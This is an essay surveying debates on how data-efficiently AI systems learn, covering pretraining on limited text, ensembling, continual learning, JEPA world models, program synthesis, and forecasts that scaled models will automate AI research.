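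The third objection is that trained models already learn quickly. A leading model can learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software correctly after reading the manual once. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the new information stays in the model's input and its parameters don't change. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that a network that looks hopelessly inefficient when it starts from random parameters can look very efficient when it starts from good ones. On that view, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is drawing on nearly two decades of pretraining.

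Byrnes replied in the comments that the brain comes out ahead even in this version of the comparison. He said no existing general learning algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after training on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. If one could, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing but attributed much of the difficulty to hardware. A Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The author estimated a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

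Byrnes has the stronger case on the narrow point, since no such system exists. But two years of driving would already be a far smaller gap than Patel's, and a few direct comparisons look even better for machines. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of the game, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. On nine of the others, people still beat every such program. In Private Eye, one of the nine, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. These nine games mostly require long planning or systematic exploration, so the gap may be wide for some kinds of learning and almost absent for others.

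### Whether a larger network would be enough

Patel uses a calculation from the Chinchilla scaling formula to argue that the brain's size alone does not explain human data efficiency. Larger networks do learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model if one synapse counts as one parameter. In the formula, the reducible loss is the sum of a size term, A/Nᵃ, and a data term, B/Dᵇ.

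The result follows in a few steps. Suppose a developer has split a fixed compute budget in the best way between parameters and data. Trading 1% more of one for 1% less of the other then makes no difference to the loss, which means that

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times the old value before the loss returned to its original level. The network could therefore reach the same loss with about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to 10. A comment on the blog post *Scaling hypothesis 2* makes the same calculation and compares the result with a gap of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

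The formula is least reliable for huge networks with little data, so this calculation isn't proof. Another problem is that the formula predicts loss, which people aren't especially good at minimizing. Branwen notes that even GPT-2 seems to guess the next token better than people do, although people understand far more. The calculation shows that making a network larger can't greatly reduce the data needed to reach a given loss. But loss doesn't capture well what people do better, so a scaling formula for loss can't predict how much data it should take to learn that.

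### Training on a fixed amount of text

Several groups have tried to get more out of a fixed amount of text by using more compute. A practical reason to do this is that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

Their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as Patel says a person encounters by adulthood. They first tried more passes through the data (epochs) and more parameters. Both helped for a while, but then the model began to memorize its training data and got worse on new text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters at every step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned this way, performance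 kept improving as models got bigger.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their outputs, a technique called ensembling. Two models of 300 million parameters can do better than one of 600 million at this scale. One explanation is that each model learns different useful features, depending on its random starting point. The table gives data efficiency as the amount of data the standard method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount these methods used.

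| Method | Measured | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble, strong weight decay | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The limits extrapolate fitted curves to infinitely many models of infinite size, so the measured column is more reliable. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the improvement, so most of the gain doesn't require a large final model. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored higher on average than a single model trained on all 73 billion, although the single model used default training settings.

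As data increased, loss fell at almost the same rate under all three methods, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. So the new methods seem to multiply data efficiency by a constant without making the curve steeper. A fivefold gain would only reduce a 200,000-fold gap to 40,000-fold.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the same question into a public contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The starting entry, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, took 47 minutes on one machine with eight GPUs and reached a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models cut the loss to 3.264. By late April 2026, the record with almost no limit on compute was 3.001, from a larger ensemble with several changes to the network design. That run took 68 hours on four machines, nearly 350 times the machine time of the starting entry and roughly 30,000 times that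 of a single pass through the text.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, have since reached 2.987, which they equate with 12.9 times the data efficiency of a simple baseline. Solomonoff's mixture of hypotheses inspired their method, which gets several ensemble members from each training run. They repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the network away from its current solution, then lower it to let the network settle into a new one, and save a copy each time it settles. Each new copy also learns to imitate the one before. A final step gives more weight to the copies that together predict unseen text best. The resulting ensemble matched a strong conventional one with less than a quarter of the training passes.

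Some of the gain may come from the imitation and the weighting rather than from variety among the models. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried several ways to make the language models in an ensemble differ more, and none clearly did better than an ensemble whose models differed only by chance.

Four papers from 2026 study training on repeated data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that repeated text calls for smaller batches than fresh text does, probably because smaller batches have noisier gradients, which make it harder to memorize. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 1 billion tokens, could reach a lower loss with smaller batches on fewer GPUs than with larger batches on more GPUs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* finds that larger models tend to need fewer epochs and stronger weight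 decay. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* also finds that larger models need fewer epochs when the amount of unique text is fixed, but that the best number hardly changes if the text grows along with the model. *Less Data, Faster Training* reports that repeating a smaller dataset can speed up learning.

The kind of text matters as well. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the total number of tokens fixed and replaced unique text with repeats. Showing a model the same mathematical text four times was almost as good as showing it four times as much new text once. With Wikipedia, more than two repeats did substantially worse. One plausible reason is that mathematical text uses the same rules repeatedly, while each encyclopedia article contains facts that appear nowhere else. If so, better algorithms could greatly reduce the data needed to learn rules, but they would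 save much less on facts, because a learner has to see each fact at least once.

These results make it hard to argue that current practice is near the limit of data efficiency. Developers have mostly had plenty of new text, so they had little reason to get more out of the old text. But even the record-setting models remain far behind a child exposed to the same amount of language. The best version of q0 correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing would get about 25%. No one has found a simple trick in how children learn, either. Many BabyLM entrants tried presenting easy material first, as parents and schools do, but it made little difference, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

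### Catapulting

Branwen has proposed a more radical way to get human-like learning out of ordinary neural networks. It keeps gradient descent but changes almost everything about how developers use it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes roughly this recipe:

1. Build a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, with many layers and all of the parameters active at once.
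2. Choose about 100 million words of text that are as varied as possible, and filter out duplicates and trivia.
3. Train with a learning rate that repeatedly climbs very high and comes back down, perhaps with heavy weight decay.
4. Keep going long after the network has memorized the text and stopped improving on new material.

At the upper end, such a network would have a million parameters for every word, enough to store the whole text many times over. It would therefore not have to find rules to save space, which was the mechanism in Branwen's earlier account of scaling. The pressure to find rules would have to come from the training process instead.

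Training can be pictured as movement through a landscape, where each possible setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is its height. To memorize a text, a network needs many parameters at precise values, so memorized solutions sit in narrow valleys. A simple general procedure needs less precision, and many settings carry it out, so its valley is wide. When the learning rate is high, large steps carry the network out of narrow valleys. When the rate falls, the network settles wherever it has landed. Over many cycles of raising and lowering the rate, it should end up in a wide valley and tend to stay there. Branwen thinks the network's enormous size matters because it creates smooth paths between valleys, which a smaller network would lack.

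If this works, the network would appear to be failing for most of its training and then improve suddenly on many tasks at once. It would retain few facts and do poorly on tests of general knowledge, but it would rarely fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause serious errors in today's networks. Branwen argues that people fit this description because they forget almost all of their early childhood, know far less than language models, develop in spurts, and reason more reliably than the models do.

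The best evidence for the mechanism comes from tiny networks. One memorised sums modulo 113 and much later, helped by regularisation, learned a general method. Raising and lowering the learning rate during training has helped other small networks, and q0 now shows that it helps a language model trained on little data. Branwen cites Kim and colleagues' results and the Slowrun as consistent with the proposal, since both favour more parameters, heavy regularisation and many epochs.

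However, q0 used 1.8 billion parameters, or 18 per token, and its reported gains came gradually. When Kim and colleagues simply trained their models for longer, the models got worse instead of recovering from memorizing. By Branwen's own account, there is essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on these learning-rate cycles in large models. One short rule covers every sum modulo 113, but nobody knows whether a few short rules underlie most of what a person learns from 100 million words.

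The proposal is also difficult to refute, because a run that never improved might have needed more time, better settings or a different test. Branwen suggests cheaper experiments that would avoid some of these problems. One is to set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and look for a training schedule that makes the error on them fall more steeply, even if average performance gets worse. Another is to train a small image classifier this way and check whether it resists adversarial examples, which a small network shouldn't do under most theories. A clear success on either would be interesting, and the second would need only one GPU.

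### A cheap learner or an expensive one

All of these methods save data by using more compute, but Byrnes expects a better algorithm to save both. In a 2025 essay, he guessed that an AI with human-level ability and speed would need about as much hardware as one gaming GPU, even to train from scratch. He bases this mainly on his views about what the brain computes, and secondarily on data efficiency.

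*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that training needs at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer GPU can offer. This is mainly because the known ways to learn more from each real example, such as practising inside a learned simulation or writing new documents based on old ones, all take extra computation. Yang and colleagues (2025) tried writing new documents, with up to a trillion tokens, and recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought, but they first had to train another model to write them. The grid patterns that Lee and colleagues used saved both data and compute, but the author expects such easy gains to run out.

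Byrnes doesn't accept that simulated practice brings machines closer to human data efficiency. A person who mentally replays a chess game uses time that could go to learning from the world, and a program that simulates 40 million games has still practiced on 40 million games. He also thinks brains and language models differ too much for the brain to be treated as a giant language model. For example, the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, and brains learn continually.

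Researchers disagree about how much computation a brain does. One group needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, which suggests that estimates based on counting synapses are too low. Byrnes responds that a physical model of a transistor has 22 parameters, though a computer only uses whether the transistor is on or off. Much of a neuron's complexity might be equally irrelevant to thinking.

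The brain's existence supports the claim that a data-efficient learner is possible. It supports the claim about a gaming GPU only if most of the brain's activity is irrelevant in this way, and nobody has shown that. Researchers looking for a better learning rule in the brain have proposed many that neurons could plausibly follow, but according to Branwen, at best they perform about as well as backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. The human advantage may come from something else, such as the brain's size or the drives that steer a child toward what is worth learning.

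### One training run, many users

Patel acknowledges, against his own argument, that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it pays for the training once and then sells the result to everyone. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth teaching, but a company can spread the cost of training a model that way over billions of sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that models could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate many jobs quickly.

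This objection is to the importance of data efficiency and doesn't affect the argument that a better learner is possible. It is strongest for common tasks, where examples are plentiful and many customers want the same thing. Patel thinks a lot of professional work, including software engineering, isn't like that, and says he would bet on higher demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. Robotics already shows the effect of scarce data. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't yet been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with the same robots.

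## The case for a different kind of learner

Ensembles and repeated training on the same text keep the usual arrangement, in which a network learns from a fixed body of data and then stops. Some researchers would change that arrangement. Rich Sutton wants an agent that learns for as long as it runs. Yann LeCun wants networks that predict abstract descriptions of the world instead of words or pixels. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, wants computers to search for short programs.

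All three rely on general methods of learning or search, as *The Bitter Lesson* recommends, and none proposes going back to hand-written rules. But they argue that scaled pretraining is the wrong general method, and each points to a kind of structure that pretraining misses.

### An agent that never stops learning

Sutton has called large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), a report on his lecture at MIT. These models use computation on a huge scale, as his own essay advised, but he regards the human data they learn from as domain knowledge supplied by people. In mid-2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes him as saying that current deep learning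 methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". On Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was slightly more positive and put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

The two founders argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation that it has to keep updating. In the MIT lecture, Sutton gave the example of other people, whose minds are as complex as the agent's own. Bigger computers don't remove the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that they also let an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model.

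If the hypothesis is right, a lot of useful structure can't be in any training set. A system that helps run a warehouse would need to learn which supplier is usually late and which conveyor jams in damp weather. Those regularities are specific to that warehouse, and some appear only after training has ended.

The obvious remedy is to keep training models after release, but this works badly with ordinary networks. They overwrite old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Over longer periods they can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues described this second failure, called loss of plasticity, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then two others, and so on through 2,000 pairs. In the 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on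 the last, about what a simple linear model achieves. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the researchers tested the network on each pair right after training it on that pair.

Several things went wrong inside the networks as training continued. More and more units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew, and the units that still worked became more alike. A new network starts with small, varied random weights, and ordinary training uses up that variety without ever renewing it. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying fresh units:

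1. Train the network with gradient descent as usual.
2. For each hidden unit, keep a running average of its usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Every so often, pick the least useful unit among those that have existed for a while.
4. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero.

The reset barely disturbs the network, because the old unit contributed little and the new one contributes nothing until training makes it useful. New units are temporarily exempt from replacement, since otherwise they would be the next ones replaced. At a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units gets a new unit every ten steps. In the team's experiments, this was enough to keep networks learning over thousands of tasks.

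Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments mainly support the narrower claim that the method preserves the ability to learn. A running average of recent usefulness could even make forgetting worse, because a unit that stores a rarely needed skill would score about as low as one that stores nothing.

Oak Lab's first research post deals with a different weakness of gradient descent. In the standard method, every weight has the same learning rate α, so a weight wᵢ that multiplies an input xᵢ changes by

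α × error × xᵢ

Suppose a system predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and the roll of a die. The die is useless, but each wrong prediction still pushes its weight up or down, so the weight keeps changing and adds noise to later predictions. Sutton's 1992 algorithm IDBD gives every weight its own learning rate αᵢ. If a weight's latest correction is in the same direction as its recent ones, αᵢ rises. If the corrections keep cancelling, as they do for the die, αᵢ shrinks and the weight settles. The post extends this to neural networks as NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the lab's own tests, while standard gradient descent fit the noise.

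These methods are parts of a larger design named OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of acting to bring something about, together with a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, lists five steps for creating them. In his MIT lecture, Sutton showed a video of a baby playing with toys, which fits the steps well:

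1. The agent constructs a feature, something it can detect, such as the sound a toy makes.
2. It sets itself the task of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option that does so, by trial and error.
4. It learns a model of the option, meaning what usually happens when it acts this way.
5. It plans with these models, so it can reason about whole skills and not just single movements.

New features can build on old ones, so the skills can become more abstract over time. The agent also ranks its features and records how useful everything has been, according to the blogger galtay's notes on the design. Sutton has graded the progress on each step, with grades from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

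*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) already described the general vision of long-lived agents that learn to predict and control what they sense, especially reward, in a world vastly more complex than they are. According to The Next Web, Oak Lab ultimately wants a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it runs on only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. But Sutton told the MIT audience that he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because nobody has reliable continual learning yet. The published results show that ordinary networks have a problem and that a fix works in modest experiments, but they don't include an agent that builds up abstractions over a long life.

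Some defenders of scaling expect to achieve continual learning without a new architecture. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both forecasters build the models in question, but the argument for their view is fairly strong. A network that starts again from random weights doesn't suffer from loss of plasticity, and a developer who has kept all the old data can train a new model on old and new data together. Between training runs, the model can keep notes and read them when needed.

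That is wasteful, though a company with many customers can afford it. It works least well in cases like the warehouse, where the new information matters to only one customer and there may be too much of it to fit in notes. The big world hypothesis implies that every model is incomplete, but it doesn't specify how much a very large frozen model leaves out, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

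### Prediction in an abstract space

LeCun objects to what networks predict. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In a July talk reported in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun called large language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but said they would not lead to real intelligence.

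A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A model that tries to generate the next frame has to fill in every detail, including many that it can't predict. If a camera on a moving car films a cyclist in front of a tree, the cyclist's path matters a lot and is fairly predictable, while the leaves move unpredictably and hardly matter but may take up more of the image. LeCun thinks that training on pixels therefore wastes effort on noise and misses the more abstract structure that makes the world predictable.

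His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a version for robots, which trains as follows:

1. An encoder E turns the current observation into an embedding, a list of numbers.
2. A predictor P takes the embedding and the robot's next action, and guesses the next embedding.
3. The robot acts, and the encoder turns the new observation into an embedding too.
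4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guess closer to the result.

In symbols, the training loss is

‖P(E(now), action) − E(next)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. It doesn't require the model to generate the next frame, so the encoder can leave out the leaves.

It can also leave out everything else. An encoder that gave every observation the same embedding, say a list of sevens, would make the next embedding trivial to predict, and the first term would fall to zero. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes this failure, representation collapse, as all embeddings converging to a constant and becoming useless. Language models avoid it because the next token is fixed by the text, and the network can't change it. A JEPA produces its own targets, so it needs the second term, λR(E), to prevent collapse. LeCun's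 group uses a version named SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction and so heavily penalizes a constant, which has no spread.

SIGReg doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained 36 models at SIGReg's default strength without capping the size of each gradient, and three suddenly collapsed. Without the cap, runs also collapsed at every other strength they tried. The cap prevented most of these failures, and none of their longer runs, which used both the cap and a lower learning rate, collapsed.

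A robot can use a trained JEPA to plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, runs the predictor forward over several possible sequences of actions, and chooses the sequence whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. This is fast because the robot doesn't generate the predicted frames as images. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from LeCun's former group at Meta, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels. LeWorldModel, a later model with about 15 million parameters, plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on large pretrained models, according to French Tech Journal, a news site that follows AMI Labs. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a network that proposes promising actions, so the planner considers fewer bad ones.

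Speed makes a planner practical but doesn't show that it has found better structure. Balestriero and LeCun tested for better structure more directly in an October 2026 paper on language. They started from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they model different kinds of data. A JEPA for text trains on pairs of texts that should have similar embeddings. Two people's descriptions of one photograph share the scene but not the wording, but two fragments of a single caption share both, so the network can reduce its loss by encoding the author's style.

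Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, separate JEPAs for images and for text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs are different observations of the same scene. They also show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA in which each pair is the start of a document and its continuation. Because the two parts share an author and a style, Balestriero and LeCun expect language models to use some of their capacity for wording.

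They checked this by training text networks of equal size on captions of 29,000 photographs, each with five captions. To compare each text network with a separate image network, they took 1,000 new photographs and looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each item in both networks. The second column of the table gives the average number of neighbours that matched. The third shows how much of the variation along the text network's 32 leading directions depended on the scene rather than the choice of caption.

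| Training method | Matching neighbours out of 10 | Explained by the scene |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, several captions of one photograph | 0.62 | 80% |
| JEPA, fragments of one caption | 0.47 | 66% |
| Next-token prediction | 0.42 | 61% |
| Chance | 0.10 | |

The JEPA in the first row had an advantage because its training data indicated which captions belonged together. Balestriero and LeCun therefore gave a next-token model the captions in pairs too, but its score rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. The training objective seems to matter, not just the extra information.

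On a much larger scale, a JEPA with 109 million parameters was trained on texts about 940 million web images. It shared an average of 1.84 of 10 neighbours with the vision model DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, shared 1.54. The JEPA was trained on 116 billion tokens, and the large language models in the comparison on 15 to 18 trillion. On the same texts, a JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, which is 42 times fewer samples and 14 times fewer tokens.

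This is impressive evidence that a different objective can find one kind of structure with far less data. However, the test measures agreement with a vision model, not the ability to reason or act, and a text encoder can't write a sentence. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, objects that the paper uses a specialized measure and an open model instead of a leading one. It makes a similar complaint about an October result in robot planning from AMI Labs, which used its own benchmark. The large JEPA also benefited from the method it outperformed, because a captioning system built on a language model wrote two of the three texts for each image. The theorem doesn't cover the predictors LeCun needs for planning, which take actions into account.

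Defenders of scaling can also point to generative models that do what LeCun considers hopeless. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), released in September, is a single model pretrained on text, images, video and 3D scenes. It generates up to a minute of video and reconstructs real scenes from photographs, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute. Its output shows that predicting detail hasn't prevented the model from learning a good deal about space, though convincing video doesn't prove good planning. JEPAs also learn by gradient descent and improve with more data, so the large laboratories could adopt and scale LeCun's objective if it proves better. AMI Labs has no product to compare yet. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot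 of secrets* (2026).

### Programs and a growing library

Chollet wants to store learned knowledge in programs instead of a network's parameters. A large network approximates a rule with a flexible curve, which may be wrong on inputs unlike the training examples, whereas a program can express the rule directly. For example, a loop that adds up a list works for any length, including lengths the learner never saw. Programs can also call one another, so a procedure from one task can be reused in the next. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of methods that combine neural networks with program search, Chaudhuri gives these as reasons why programs can generalize better from few examples.

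The difficulty is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by making useful programs shorter. It repeats a cycle of solving tasks, abstracting from the solutions and practising.

In a simplified version of its language, "fold" combines the items of a list, "zip" pairs up two lists, and "fold(list, 0, +)" starts from 0 and adds every item. Suppose that DreamCoder has solved three tasks:

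- The total of a list is fold(list, 0, +), which takes 4 symbols.
- The dot product of two vectors, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is fold(zip(u, v, ×), 0, +), which takes 7.
- The squared length of a vector is fold(zip(v, v, ×), 0, +), which also takes 7.

In the abstraction step, the system looks for recurring fragments. All three programs contain fold(…, 0, +), so it can name that fragment "sum". The definition takes 4 symbols, counting the blank, but the programs shrink to 2, 5 and 5. The total falls from 18 symbols to 16, so the function is worth keeping. The fragment sum(zip(…, …, ×)) now appears in two programs. Naming it "dot" would take 5 symbols and shorten each use by 2, so it becomes worthwhile when a third task needs it. The squared length can then be written as dot(v, v).

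Adding useful functions reduces the search much more than it reduces storage. If the language starts with ten symbols, there are 10⁷, or 10 million, strings of seven symbols to consider. Adding "sum" and "dot" brings the total to twelve symbols, but the dot product then takes only three of them, and there are 12³, or 1,728, strings of that length. However, functions that a program doesn't need make it harder to find, because twelve symbols can form almost 36 million strings of seven.

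Practice helps with that. DreamCoder makes up random programs from its current library, runs them, and trains a neural network to guess from the results which functions each program used. In the next round of solving, the network suggests which functions to try first. It might learn to suggest "dot" when the input is two lists and the output is a single number.

Chaudhuri shows part of the library that DreamCoder built from data generated by physics equations. It contains vector addition, the dot product and an inverse-square function, none of which was in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues reported that after eight cycles the system had found programs for 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. DreamCoder was given simple numerical operations and tasks with neat solutions, so this is far from learning physics by watching the world.

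Programs can also do well on messier data. A method called NEAR learned a program that recognizes when laboratory mice are sniffing each other. The program has nine fitted numbers and an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. A person can read it and see that it depends mostly on the distance between the mice. But the language it was written in already had functions for selecting distance and acceleration, so people had done some of the discovery in advance.

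In an interview summarized by the website Summify, Chollet said that scaling produces results but isn't necessarily optimal. When his company, Ndea, launched in January 2025, it planned to guide program search with deep learning and considered the two equally important, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea now wants to go further and replace the fitted curve with the simplest symbolic model that explains the data.

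That requires a new way to search. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and programs don't have one. Changing × to + in the dot product may change the result completely, and there is no symbol halfway between them to test first. Ndea proposes a method called "symbolic descent". According to Envisioning's *Symbolic descent*, it searches for the shortest possible programs and still depends on new search algorithms. Ndea's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, made the related point in February 2026 that faster search matters less than making the right parts of the search space searchable at all. The company has a team of 15, according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*. It has explained clearly what it wants, but DreamCoder's results are still better evidence for program search than anything about symbolic descent.

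The best reply from defenders of scaling is that large language models have become very good at suggesting programs. Chaudhuri identifies scalability as the main problem with older search methods and describes how researchers began using neural networks to guide the search, first small ones and then large models trained on code. In FunSearch, a language model proposes changes to programs, and the system tests the results and builds on the best ones. Mathematicians have used it to find new constructions. Coding agents similarly write a program, run it and revise it. On this view, scaled models do program search, and a better pretrained model improves the search.

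Chollet could answer that such a model needed training on an enormous amount of human-written code to become a good guide, whereas DreamCoder built its library from a small set of basic functions. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it would be stronger if a system like DreamCoder could handle the range of problems that coding agents now do.

### Common ground and contradictions

Each programme aims for a learner that builds its own reusable parts and keeps them in a form it can plan or compute with. The programmes differ on almost everything else about those parts.

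| | Oak Lab | AMI Labs | Ndea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable part | A skill and a model of its effects | An embedding and a predictor | A named function or short program |
| What guides learning | Reward, and tasks the agent sets itself | Errors in predicting embeddings | Fit to the data and brevity |
| How learning happens | Gradient descent with adjustable learning rates and fresh units | Gradient descent | Search over programs |

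Sutton and LeCun seem to disagree about whether the world has a single good representation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* treats the Platonic hypothesis and the big world hypothesis as implying opposite futures. If models converge on the process that generates reality, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, an agent could learn it from sufficiently varied simulations and then work anywhere. If the world is too big for that, the agent has to keep choosing what to remember and what to forget. The two views are partly compatible, because Balestriero and LeCun's theorem concerns only the leading directions of a representation. Small agents might agree on those directions and still need to learn local details as they go.

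LeCun and Sutton disagree less than they used to about when a system should learn. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, developed by LeCun and colleagues at New York University, that responds during planning to surprises such as an object that weighs less than expected. The model is much narrower than Sutton's lifelong agent, but it is a step in the same direction.

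Sutton and Chollet disagree more. Sutton wants an agent's mind to contain "nothing specific to the world", while a program search has to start from some language and depends heavily on how well that language is chosen. The distance functions in the mouse program are the kind of built-in knowledge that *The Bitter Lesson* warns about. DreamCoder's growing library reduces the dependence on such choices but doesn't remove it. LeCun's networks don't need a starting language, but they also don't produce a rule that anyone can read, check or run on a longer list.

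These disagreements make it hard to treat the three programmes as joint evidence against scaling. Their proponents agree that today's models miss something, but if Chollet is right that the missing structure is short symbolic programs, neither fresh units nor better embeddings would be enough to find it.

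## The case that scaled models will find their own replacement

LeCun, Sutton and Chollet disagree about what today's models are missing, but people may not have to settle the question. A fourth group expects scaled models to become good enough at AI research to find a better learning algorithm. That algorithm might resemble LeCun's predictors or Chollet's program search, or it might be something nobody has proposed. This group can accept most criticisms of gradient descent, because its argument only requires gradient descent to produce a model that can do this research.

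Pachocki thinks this could begin soon. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-4's log-perplexity at about 0.91 and writes that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He considers a "similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027 and expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70.

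The loss figures alone can't support that date. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so we can't tell from a fall in loss to 0.70 whether a model will be able to redesign pretraining. Pachocki also knows about unreleased work, which is a good reason to take the forecast seriously but makes it hard for anyone else to check.

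### From mathematics to AI research

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His argument runs roughly as follows, with steps 5 and 6 drawn mainly from a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026):

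1. Models have become extremely good at well-defined problems. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.
2. They got this far without much ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields.
3. AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains better models.
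4. Good recipes often come from combining known ideas and testing them persistently, which models do well.
5. Researchers can measure progress automatically, for example by the loss on text that a model has not seen.
6. A better learning algorithm usually helps with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for predicting text and generating images too.
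7. Models that are good at this narrow kind of research will therefore soon make AI better in general.

The second step is a reply to Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel accepts this but points out that they solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway.

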